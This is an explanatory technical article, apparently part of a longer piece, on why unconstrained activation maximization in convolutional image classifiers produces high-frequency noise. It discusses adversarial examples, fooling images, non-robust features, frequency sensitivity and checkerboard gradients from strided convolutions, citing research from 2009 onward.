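# Why unregularized activation maximization yields adversarial noise

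## What is activation maximization, and what does it produce without constraints?

Activation maximization is a technique for studying neural networks that process images. A program starts from a blank or random image and gradually changes its pixels until a chosen part of the network responds as strongly as possible. Researchers then examine the image for clues to what that part detects, a practice called feature visualization. Without constraints on the pixels, the image is usually fine-grained noise. The network responds strongly to this noise, but a person can make out little or nothing in it.

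Most networks in this literature are convolutional, which means they pass an image through a series of layers that each slide a set of small filters across their input. Each filter's output is a channel, a map of how strongly the filter's pattern is present at each position. A single entry in that map is a neuron, or unit. A classification network ends with one score for each class, such as "strawberry" or "fox". The usual training set is ImageNet, whose standard version has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

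### The search, step by step

Let x be an image and a(x) the activation of the chosen unit when the network processes x. The goal is to find the x that maximizes a(x). Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, posed the problem in this form and gave the technique its name. No formula yields the answer directly, because a(x) is a complicated function that may have many local peaks. The usual method is gradient ascent, which repeats one update:

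x ← x + η∇a(x)

The input gradient ∇a(x) contains the derivative of the activation with respect to each pixel, and the step size η is a small positive number.

Each step begins with a forward pass, in which the network processes the current image layer by layer and computes the activation a(x). The program then uses backpropagation to work from the chosen unit back to the input, multiplying derivatives by the chain rule, which gives one number for each color value of each pixel. If the number is 2, slightly increasing that color value raises the activation by about twice the increase. If the number is negative, slightly decreasing the color value raises the activation. The program adds η times each number to the corresponding color value and repeats the process, often for hundreds or thousands of steps. Training a network also uses backpropagation, but Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013)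 point out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that training adjusts the network's weights, whereas here the weights stay fixed and only the image changes.

For a small step, the activation rises by roughly η‖∇a(x)‖², the step size times the squared length of the gradient. The update weights each change to the image only by how much it raises a(x), whether the change sketches part of a dog's ear or adds faint static.

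The function a can be the activation of one neuron at one position, or of a whole channel summed over all positions, which is the objective behind most of the images in *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. It can also be the score of a class. In that case researchers usually maximize the raw score (the logit) rather than the probability, which the network computes with the softmax function by rescaling all the scores so that they sum to one. Simonyan and colleagues explained that the probability of "fox" also goes up when the scores of the other classes go down, so an image can reach a high probability without much evidence of a fox. Olah and colleagues also got better images from logits, but they suggested another possible reason, that the softmax function is harder to optimize through.

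Searching a dataset for the photographs that most activate a unit would be easier than optimizing an image, but a photograph contains many things, and the unit may respond to only one of them. An optimized image can in principle separate what causes the response from what merely accompanies it, and this advantage is lost when the optimization produces noise.

### Pixel space and natural images

A color image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. We can treat it as a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, one for each number. Changing the image moves this point in some direction, and the input gradient is the direction in which the activation rises fastest.

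Spatial frequency describes how quickly an image varies from place to place. A clear sky that darkens gradually toward the horizon has low spatial frequency. A pattern that flips between light and dark from one pixel to the next has the highest frequency the grid can hold. Natural images consist mostly of low-frequency content, but the images that raw gradient ascent produces do not, according to *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025).

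Almost all points in pixel space look like television static. The images that a camera might record occupy a thin region called the natural-image manifold. Researchers describe it as low-dimensional because a photograph can vary in far fewer ways (the pose of an animal, the light, the viewpoint) than it has pixels. An off-manifold direction is a change that leads out of this region. Gradient ascent on raw pixels has no built-in tendency to stay inside it.

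### Adversarial examples, fooling images and adversarial training

The noise is closely related to adversarial examples. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced that term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* for photographs altered by an imperceptible but carefully chosen change, which they found could alter a network's prediction arbitrarily. The standard illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also uses, is a picture of a panda that the network classifies correctly until someone perturbs it. A person cannot tell the original x from the altered image x̃, and the distance ‖x − x̃‖ is very small.

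*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) introduced the term "fooling images" for images that people cannot recognize but that a network assigns to a familiar class with near certainty. They are not made from a photograph. Newer models have a similar weakness. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes sparse, visibly artificial images that CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, scores as close matches to a caption.

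Adversarial training is a defense against adversarial examples. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L, a measure of the network's error, small on the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced each image with the worst nearby version of it:

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

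In this formula, x is an image, y is its correct label, E is the average over the data, and δ is a change to the image. The set S contains the changes the attacker may make; Mądry and colleagues mostly used the set in which no pixel value moves by more than a small amount ε. The inner maximization searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed images. The program solves the inner problem by taking several gradient steps on the pixels, moving the image back into the permitted range after each one. This is nearly the same operation as activation maximization, except that it starts from a real photograph, raises the loss instead of a unit's activation, and can change the image only slightly.

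A network trained this way is called robust, and one trained in the ordinary way is called standard. Robustness is a matter of degree. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues' best network classified only 46% of images correctly under the strongest attack they tried. Unlike standard networks, robust ones often yield recognizable images under unconstrained activation maximization, which makes them a useful comparison.

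### From readable patterns to noise

The first published results did not look like noise. Erhan and colleagues studied deep belief networks and stacked denoising autoencoders, two kinds of network that learn without labels, using 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural photographs. They started from random pixels nine times for each unit, and most runs arrived at roughly the same pattern. Some units in the third layer produced shapes resembling digits, and with the photographic patches some produced corners. With patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the runs no longer converged on a single solution. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked on the smaller images because those data were simple, and doubted that it would work on much larger ones.

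This early success is hard to compare with later results because several conditions differed at once. The images had 784 or 144 dimensions instead of 150,528. The search was also partly constrained, since the program rescaled the image after every step to the average norm (overall magnitude) of the training examples. The photographic patches had been whitened, which gives coarse and fine detail roughly equal strength, so fine patterns were less unusual in them than in an ordinary photograph. None of the networks was a convolutional classifier.

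Simonyan and colleagues brought the technique to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They too used a constraint. Writing I for the image and S(I) for the class score, they maximized

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

The second term is an L2 penalty, which grows with the squared size of the pixel values and is weighted by λ. The resulting pictures had some recognizable features, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles. Nguyen and colleagues then repeated the procedure but maximized the softmax probability instead, running the ascent until the network's confidence reached 99.99%. These images were mostly unrecognizable. Adding regularization, the general term for constraints like the L2 penalty, made the images easier to recognize but slightly lowered the network's confidence.

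In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) wrote that gradient-based images tend to be collections of "hacks" that happen to cause high activations. Some of these images contain extreme pixel values, some contain regular patterns of high spatial frequency, and some repeat a familiar motif many times with no overall layout. Only the high-frequency patterns are noise in the strict sense. Repeated motifs are a different failure, since the image may contain many recognizable fragments without showing an object.

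Yosinski and colleagues matched their remedies to these faults. They changed the update to

x ← r(x + η∇a(x))

where r is an operation that makes the image slightly more regular after each step. One version of r shrinks all pixel values toward zero, which counters extreme values. Another blurs the image, which removes high frequencies. Two more set the least important pixels to zero. The last two were necessary because the gradient is almost never exactly zero anywhere, so even pixels far from the main object keep drifting, each adding its small share to the activation. The group tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that complemented each other. In their judgment a viewer could then guess the class from a set of such images in nearly every case. They drew the conclusion that earlier constraints had been too weak, and that a classifier's weights contain more information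 about whole objects than the unregularized images had suggested.

The same paper offers a tentative explanation for the high frequencies. The first layer of a convolutional network contains edge filters of various frequencies, and the low-frequency ones respond far more strongly to natural images. Yosinski and colleagues measured an average activation of 90 for the five lowest-frequency filters and 5.4 for the five highest. To use both kinds of signal, the second layer may need larger weights on the high-frequency filters. The backward pass multiplies by these same weights, so the gradient at the pixels would contain too much fine detail. The larger weights are an assumption, and Yosinski and colleagues called for more study before any firm conclusion.

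Olah and colleagues, working with the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet, gave the description that many later papers cite. They wrote that optimizing an image to make a neuron fire produces "a kind of neural network optical illusion", full of noise and meaningless high-frequency patterns, even when the step size is carefully tuned. They considered the patterns closely related to adversarial examples. They did not claim to fully understand why the patterns form, but they thought that strided convolutions and pooling, which reduce an image's resolution inside the network, played an important part.

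They also noted that if the optimization runs long enough, some of what the neuron actually detects tends to appear as well, although the high-frequency patterns still dominate the image. This counts against the simplest explanation of the noise, that the neuron detects nothing recognizable. Both the feature and the noise can raise the neuron's activation.

Constraints suppress the noise. Olah and colleagues arranged the available methods on a spectrum from no regularization to a plain search through dataset photographs. In between are penalties on high frequencies, random shifts and rotations of the image during optimization, and learned models of natural images. The learned models give the most realistic pictures, but they make it hard to tell what came from the network under study and what came from the model of natural images.

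### The problem in current models

The problem persists in recent work on several kinds of network. Zhu and Cangelosi visualized three convolutional networks and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches that exchange information through attention. They say that optimizing pixels directly often produces noisy, high-frequency artifacts, and for all four networks they optimized the image's frequency components instead. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) maximized directions that represent concepts such as "car" in the activation space of the classifier ResNet50. They found that the naive version of this method often produces high-frequency artifacts like those in adversarial examples. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) reports high-frequency artifacts and a lack of consistent global structure, two of the faults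 on the 2015 list, for vision networks assembled from many modules.

Related searches need the same precautions. *Hypersolid* (2026) targets a whole internal representation instead of a single unit, adjusting pixels until the network's representation of the new image matches that of a real photograph. It still penalizes differences between neighboring pixels to suppress high-frequency noise and checkerboard artifacts. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) synthesized images for words such as "Jupiter" from Gemma 3 4B, a model that handles both language and images. Because unconstrained pixel optimization can exploit quirks of a particular model, they built each image as a sum of layers at many resolutions, from 8 × 8 to 448 × 448, and added random shifts and noise. Even so, when another model had to name the content without a category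 hint, it reliably recognized only the animal images.

Wybitul and colleagues took the layered construction from *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025), which argues that the same optimization can produce adversarial patterns and natural-looking images, and that the two differ only in how their structure is spread across coarse and fine scales.

The most direct recent evidence comes from *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026), which applied activation maximization to the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. The researchers optimized the model's compressed representation of the image rather than its pixels, normally starting from an image the model had generated with the target feature turned up. Without this starting image, every channel tested in the calibration runs collapsed into high-frequency noise, so working in a compressed representation does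 not by itself prevent noise. Optimization can also raise a channel's activation far above its normal range and still produce a poor image. Two of the channels described normally have activations of about 3 to 5 and 2.5 to 3.5. Optimization drove them to 14.3 and 11.7, but the images for one mixed animal fragments and those for the other often degenerated into noise.

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) propose drawing explanatory images from a distribution proportional to p(x)·exp(βa(x)), where p(x) is the probability density of natural images, a(x) is the unit's activation, and β controls how much weight the activation receives. The first factor favors images that could occur naturally, and the second favors images that excite the unit. Unconstrained activation maximization in effect drops the first factor. Zhou and colleagues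 restore this factor with a diffusion model when they visualize features of DINOv3, a recent vision model. In *Structured Visual Landscape*, Zhao and Wang (2026) generate preferred images with a learned model, without running an optimization for each image.

### Proposed causes

Researchers have proposed several causes for the noise, and more than one may contribute. The noise may arise by the same mechanism as adversarial examples. Strided convolutions and pooling put checkerboard patterns into the gradient. Training may leave the network's response to off-manifold directions unconstrained, and it may also reward non-robust features, patterns that predict the label on real data but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. Superposition may also contribute, since a network that represents more features than it has dimensions has features that overlap and interfere. Finally, the noise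 may depend on how gradient ascent measures distance. It does this pixel by pixel, and switching to a different measure, known as preconditioning, would change the path it follows.

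## Is the noise the same thing as an adversarial example?

The noise is closely related to an adversarial perturbation but not quite the same, because activation maximization and the search for adversarial examples follow the input gradient under different conditions. Some experiments on adversarial examples therefore apply directly to the noise, while others apply only by analogy.

### One gradient, two searches

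| | Adversarial example | Unconstrained activation maximization |
|---|---|---|
| Starting image | A photograph the network classifies correctly | A blank or random image |
| Size of the change | Very small, usually with a fixed limit ε | No limit |
| Target | A wrong class, or a higher loss for the correct one | The activation of any unit, channel or class |
| What a person sees | The original photograph | Usually noise |

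The match is closest when both searches aim at a class. Let S_t be the score of the target class t, and p_j the probability the network gives to class j. An attacker who wants to raise the probability of t follows the direction

∇ log p_t = ∇S_t − Σ_j p_j ∇S_j

The term ∇S_t raises the target's score, and the sum lowers the scores of whichever classes currently have high probability. Activation maximization of the raw score uses ∇S_t alone, so its steps differ from those of the adversarial search only by that sum.

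Only the perturbation in an adversarial example corresponds to the noise, since activation maximization has no photograph to cover the pattern.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r that makes a network assign a chosen wrong label l to the image x + r. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimized

c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. The number c sets how heavily the size of the change counts, and they searched for a suitable value. They used L-BFGS, an optimizer that combines gradients with an estimate of how the gradients are changing. It succeeded for every network and every image they tried. For AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, the average change over 64 examples was 0.0065, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

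They also compared these changes with random ones. On MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 made the networks misclassify every image. Random noise of size 1, more than fifteen times as large, left the digits barely readable, but the networks still classified 51% of them correctly. Whether a change fools a network evidently depends far more on its direction than on its size.

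### How faint changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that a single linear unit already behaves this way. Such a unit multiplies each color value x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the results, so its activation is w·x. If we add a change δ to the image, the activation becomes

w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ

Suppose no color value may move by more than ε. Each term w_iδ_i is largest when δ_i has the same sign as w_i and the full size ε. The best permitted change is therefore δ = ε·sign(w), and it raises the activation by

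ε Σ|w_i| = ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights have average size m and the image has d color values, the increase is εmd. The limit ε on each value stays the same as images get larger, but the total effect grows.

The 224 × 224 color image from the previous section has d = 150,528. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 1/255, a single brightness step, then the change to each color value contributes 0.01/255, or about 0.00004, and together the changes add about 5.9 to the activation. If we choose the sign of each change at random instead, most of the contributions cancel. A sum of d equal-sized terms with random signs is typically about √d times one term, or about 0.015 here. The two sets of changes are equally faint, but the aligned set has √d ≈ 388 times the effect. The ratio is smaller when the weights vary in size, and would be about 310 for weights drawn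 from a normal distribution.

This explains why a pattern too faint to see can have a large effect, but not why the pattern looks like noise. If w were a smooth, blurry picture of a dog, moving each color value one step toward that picture would also add 5.9 to the activation, and nobody would see that change either. For a linear unit, the input gradient is w everywhere. After t steps of gradient ascent, the image is x₀ + tηw, the starting image plus an increasingly strong copy of the weights, so the result looks like noise only if the weights do.

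Weights can be hard to interpret even in simple models. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate was 1.6%. Perturbing the images with the sign pattern of its weights at ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. They remarked that a person would not readily connect this pattern with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

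### From a linear unit to a deep network

A deep network is not linear, and its input gradient changes from one image to the next. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that modern networks are nevertheless close to linear, because designers choose components that are easy to train. The common ReLU unit, for example, passes positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a network is nearly linear around an image, one large step should be enough to fool it. They tested this with

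x̃ = x + ε·sign(∇J)

where J is the network's loss on the correct label. A single step at ε = 0.25 caused a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, to misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. People can see a change of that size but can still read the digits. A convolutional version misclassified 87.15% of CIFAR10 images at ε = 0.1.

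They also varied ε along this direction for a single digit. The class scores changed almost linearly with ε, and the wrong answers remained stable over a wide range. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets scattered densely among ordinary images, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals. Broad, continuous regions of wrong answers fit the linear account better.

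The linear account only describes the network near one image, but unconstrained activation maximization may take hundreds of steps and end far from where it began. Many small contributions still add up at each step, but the final image no longer reflects one fixed set of weights. Layers can also amplify a change as it passes through the network. Szegedy and colleagues calculated upper bounds on this amplification, ranging from 2.75 to 11 across AlexNet's eight weight layers. The product of the bounds is roughly 790,000, although a particular change may grow far less.

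The argument also does not make the weakness inevitable, because the weakness depends on training as well as on the kind of model. A shallow linear model cannot stay constant around each training image while giving different answers to different images, but a deep network can. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained the maxout network on adversarial examples as well as ordinary digits, its error rate under the same one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

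The calculation also assumes that the weights keep the same average size as the image grows. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that this is unrealistic. Training normally starts with random weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n for a neuron with n inputs, which keeps signals at a similar strength from layer to layer. The sizes of d such weights add up to a total that grows like √d rather than d. In the example above, weights of size 1/√d would be about 0.0026, and the aligned change would add only 1.5 to the activation. The random change shrinks by the same factor, so the aligned change is still 388 times larger.

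They proved that this √d growth holds for a wide class of deep networks under several assumptions:

- Each ReLU blocks half of its inputs, independently of the weights.
- No path through the network crosses the same layer twice.
- The weights average zero and have variance 2/n.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and the weights of a single neuron are uncorrelated.
- For the result about individual pixels, every pixel has the same pattern of connections to the output. Convolutional networks nearly satisfy this, except at the image borders.

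These assumptions describe a network before training. The theorems also leave out residual connections, which carry a layer's input around it and are used in many current networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore checked the prediction on trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighboring pixels, and trained a similar network at each size. The summed size of the gradient still grew like √d, and the networks became easier to attack, while accuracy on ordinary images did not change. Copying pixels adds no information, so extra detail in the photographs cannot have caused the gradient's growth. Sufficiently strong adversarial training removed this growth.

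Part of the effect therefore occurs without training. Even an untrained network responds far more to a change aligned with its gradient than to a random one, and the aligned change need not correspond to anything in natural images.

### Fooling images and a search without gradients

Fooling images are closer to activation maximization than ordinary adversarial examples are, because they don't start from a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues produced some without any search. They fed 10,000 samples of random static to a maxout network trained on digits and counted an error whenever it gave any digit a probability above 0.5. The error rate was 98.35%, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR10 had an error rate of 93.4%. They argue that the scores of nearly linear models keep growing as an image moves away from the training data, so confidence can be highest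 where there was no training data. A radial basis function network, whose units respond only near particular stored points, made no such errors.

Random static produces some classes more easily than others. Almost half of the CIFAR10 network's false answers were "frog", and none were "airplane". Taking a single gradient step toward a chosen class succeeded in 75.3% of attempts on average, and in 24.7% for "airplane", the hardest class. This is in effect one step of activation maximization from a random start, and the images still looked like static.

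Nguyen and colleagues also made fooling images with an evolutionary algorithm, in addition to the gradient-based ones described in the previous section. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. In each round, it copies one of these images, changes the copy at random, and saves the result for any class where it scores higher than the current image. It uses only the network's output probabilities, not gradients.

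*Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* tested two ways of encoding an image. In the direct encoding, each pixel starts at a random value and changes independently. On MNIST, every run took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that the network classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence, and none of the images resembled a digit. The method was less successful on ImageNet, where the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes had images with at least 99%.

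In the indirect version, a small network computes each pixel's color from its position, which favors symmetry and repetition. After 5,000 generations, the images reached a median confidence of 88.11%, close to the 86.7% for real photographs that the classifier labeled correctly. Most were regular patterns rather than static, and many contained something distinctive of their class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball", without showing the object.

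Because this search only compared scores, its images cannot have come from errors in the gradient, such as checkerboard patterns. The network itself gives high scores to patterns that people do not recognize, so fooling images are not only a product of backpropagation. The gradient may still affect what the noise looks like. The direct search started from static and changed pixels one by one, so static was a likely result. The indirect search was biased toward regular shapes and found them. A network evidently gives high scores to many kinds of meaningless image, and the search method influences which kind it finds. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the region a classifier assigns to a class is much larger than the region its real examples occupy.

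The difficulty of the direct search on ImageNet also fits the linear argument. The effects of random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out, whereas the gradient gives the right sign of change for every pixel. Gradient ascent on the same network reached 99.99% confidence.

Training on fooling images made networks harder to fool on ImageNet but not on MNIST. Nguyen and colleagues added the images to the training data as an extra class, then evolved new ones against the retrained network. The search still succeeded after fifteen rounds of this on MNIST. For ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained ImageNet network had apparently learned to recognize the style of these images in general, since it also put 64% of a set of similar but recognizable pictures into the extra class.

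### Does the noise carry information?

A pattern could raise a score by exploiting an accident of one network's weights, or it could contain something that helps to predict the class. Transfer between networks gives some evidence about which is happening. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on each. Adversarial examples made for the first network fooled the second only 5.9% of the time. Enlarging the changes to a size of 0.1 raised the rate to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. The networks shared no training images, so the perturbations must exploit something that both had learned. Nguyen and colleagues also found partial transfer. Two ImageNet networks with the same design but different random starting weights agreed on the label of about 64% of the evolved images, compared with around 20% for two different designs,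 AlexNet and GoogLeNet.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that much of what networks share consists of non-robust features. They define a feature as a function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

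which means that it correlates with the label. It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust. The linear unit shows how such a feature can exist. A faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels may be slightly stronger in cats than in dogs. Its sum over those pixels then predicts the label, but a tiny change to each pixel, aligned with the pattern, is enough to reverse the prediction. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, whether it is an ear or a faint texture.

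To test this, Ilyas and colleagues slightly perturbed each image in a training set so that a standard network assigned it to another class, then relabeled the image with that class. A picture that looks like a dog to a person might now be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabeled images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet |
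|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, each class always moved to the same other class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR10. The last row is the most informative because the visible object there reliably predicts the wrong label, so a network that learned from the object would do worse than guessing on the test photographs. The network did much better than guessing, and only the perturbation linked the images to their new labels in a way that would help on those photographs.

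The result with random labels is weaker evidence, because a perturbation may also faintly contain visible features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect with ten linear features that are provably robust to small changes. A classifier using only these features and trained on the randomly relabeled images reached 23.5% on CIFAR10, so robust features account for part of the accuracy. On the data with fixed relabeling, it reached 6.81%, which is below chance. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy there.

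Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that perturbations can also work without such features. The method attacks one network while ten others, trained on the same task from different starting weights, act as a check. Each step moves the image in the direction

−(∇L(f, x, t) + average over i of ∇L(f_i, x, y))

where L is the loss, f is the network under attack, t is the wrong label, f_i are the other networks and y is the correct label. The step pushes f toward the wrong answer and keeps the others at the right one. The resulting images fooled f 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary attacks transferred in 52.1% of cases. When Nakkiran repeated the relabeling experiment with the new perturbations, accuracy on ordinary photographs was just 2.5%, against 23.7% with ordinary ones.

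Nakkiran also built a task in which the data contain no fragile patterns. Every image is black or white except for slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. A deep network that was trained until it had memorized even the wrong labels changed its answer on almost all test images after a change of 0.01.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted these results. They had meant to claim only that many adversarial examples, not all, come from useful features, and that fixing accidental faults will therefore not remove the problem. They added that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer between networks and that a new network learns nothing from them, which strengthens the evidence for a link between transfer and useful features.

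Nakkiran describes the gradient as having one component that adds real features of the target class and another, closer to random, that leads away from natural images. Ordinary adversarial attacks follow both, and removing the first component required ten extra networks. Activation maximization does nothing to separate them, so its noise probably contains some class information mixed with patterns specific to one network.

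None of the relabeling experiments used images made by activation maximization, but another construction by Ilyas and colleagues comes close. They started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the last hidden layer of a standard network responded as it did to a given training photograph. This sets the values of many units at once instead of maximizing one. The resulting images mostly resembled the starting image, yet a new network trained on them classified ordinary photographs well. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran the same kind of optimization from random noise, and the results also looked like noise.

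Li and colleagues disputed calling such patterns useful. They built datasets of robust and non-robust features in this way and trained networks on them with ordinary supervised classification and three methods that use no labels. Contrastive learning matches altered versions of the same image, masked image modeling fills in hidden patches, and diffusion models remove added noise. For each method, they divided the accuracy of a simple classifier built on the learned representation by the accuracy reached with the original images. On CIFAR10, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of smaller photographs, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 under supervised training but below 0.15 under contrastive learning and diffusion. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained with labels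 but poorly between training methods.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This is consistent with the relabeling result, since a pattern can help a supervised classifier and be nearly useless to other learners. The disagreement is largely about whether "useful" should mean useful to one kind of learner or to many. The narrower meaning matters more for feature visualization, because the aim is to learn what a particular network responds to, even if no other kind of network would respond to it.

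The noise also appears in networks trained without labels. Li and colleagues extracted non-robust features from networks trained by the three label-free methods too, and these transferred just as poorly. In Szokalski and Modrzejewski's experiments, described earlier, the diffusion model Stable Diffusion also collapsed into noise.

If part of the noise is informative, suppressing it hides features that the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues raised this objection to visualization methods that force images to look natural. They argued that no explanation can be both readable and faithful to a standard network, because the network relies on patterns people cannot read. How serious this problem is depends on how much of the noise consists of such features, which the experiments on adversarial examples do not measure.

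### High frequencies as a usable signal

Fine detail in photographs could supply many of these features. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) used the Fourier transform, which splits an image into patterns of different spatial frequency, to keep only the high frequencies. The resulting images were almost invisible until rescaled for display, but networks trained and tested on them still classified more than 50% of ImageNet images correctly. Networks given only very low frequencies, which made the images look like blobs of color, reached just over 30%.

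These networks were given only filtered images, so their accuracy shows that high frequencies contain information about the class, but not that a network trained on complete photographs uses that information. *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) separates each image into a low-frequency and a high-frequency part. It argues that convolutional networks do exploit the high-frequency part, and that this is why their successes and failures can look strange to people.

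Yin and colleagues also tested networks trained on complete images by adding noise of one frequency at a time. Standard networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. This sensitivity gives gradient ascent many high-frequency patterns that change the output, though it does not prove that a network relies on those frequencies to recognize objects. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations of standard networks contain more high-frequency content than those of adversarially trained networks, which shift toward low frequencies.

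This preference varies between networks. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measured it by taking the Fourier transform of the input gradient. They found that the frequencies a network was most sensitive to depended on the dataset, training method and architecture.

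## How do strided convolutions and pooling create checkerboard gradients?

Some of the high-frequency content in a network's gradient comes from its architecture and is present before training. In a typical convolutional classifier, strided convolutions and pooling layers reduce a 224 × 224 image to a 7 × 7 map by halving the height and width five times. On the backward pass, these layers give neighboring pixels unequal shares of the gradient, which creates a fine grid pattern.

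### The backward pass through a strided convolution

The weights of a convolutional filter form its kernel, and the stride is the distance the kernel moves between one output and the next. Take a one-dimensional image with pixels x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, a kernel with the weights w₀, w₁ and w₂, and a stride of 2. The outputs are

z_j = w₀x_{2j} + w₁x_{2j+1} + w₂x_{2j+2}

Let g_j be the derivative of the chosen unit's activation a with respect to z_j. By the chain rule, the gradient at pixel i adds up g_j times the connecting weight for every output that includes the pixel:

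∂a/∂x_i = Σ_j g_j w_{i−2j}

Weights outside the kernel count as zero. This operation is a transposed convolution, which older papers often call deconvolution. For each g_j, it places a copy of the kernel, multiplied by g_j, on the pixels. The copies start two pixels apart and add up where they overlap. Image generators use the same operation in the forward pass to enlarge a small map into a picture. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, compare it to using every point in the small image to paint a square in the larger one.

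The windows cover pixels 0 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 6 and so on. Apart from the image border, every even-numbered pixel belongs to two windows and every odd-numbered pixel to one. Odena and colleagues call this uneven overlap, and it occurs whenever the stride does not divide the kernel size. If all the weights and all the g_j are 1, the gradient is 2, 1, 2, 1.

In two dimensions, the horizontal and vertical patterns multiply, so rows of 4, 2, 4, 2 alternate with rows of 2, 1, 2, 1. One pixel in four receives four times as much gradient as its diagonal neighbors, although nothing in the image distinguishes them.

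Real kernels have learned weights, which can strengthen or weaken the grid. If the g_j are all equal to 1, even pixels receive w₀ + w₂ and odd pixels receive w₁. The grid vanishes only when these are equal, as with the weights 1, 2, 1. Training could find such weights, but Odena and colleagues observed that image generators have difficulty learning them. Even generators whose kernel sizes avoid uneven overlap often learn weights that produce a similar pattern. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example, a 2 × 2 kernel with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 and a stride of 2. Every pixel belongs to exactly one window, yet one pixel in four receives a gradient of −1 and the others +1.

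The most extreme case is a 1 × 1 convolution with stride 2, which uses only one pixel from each 2 × 2 block, so the other three receive no gradient through that layer. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) note in *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* that the common classifiers ResNet34 and ResNet50 both contain such layers. These layers usually sit on a shortcut beside a branch with larger filters, and the unused pixels can still receive some gradient through that branch.

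The grid appears even when the gradient is calculated correctly, because a pixel that belongs to more windows has more influence on the output, and changing it raises the activation more. The grid is unrelated to the content of the image.

### How the pattern compounds

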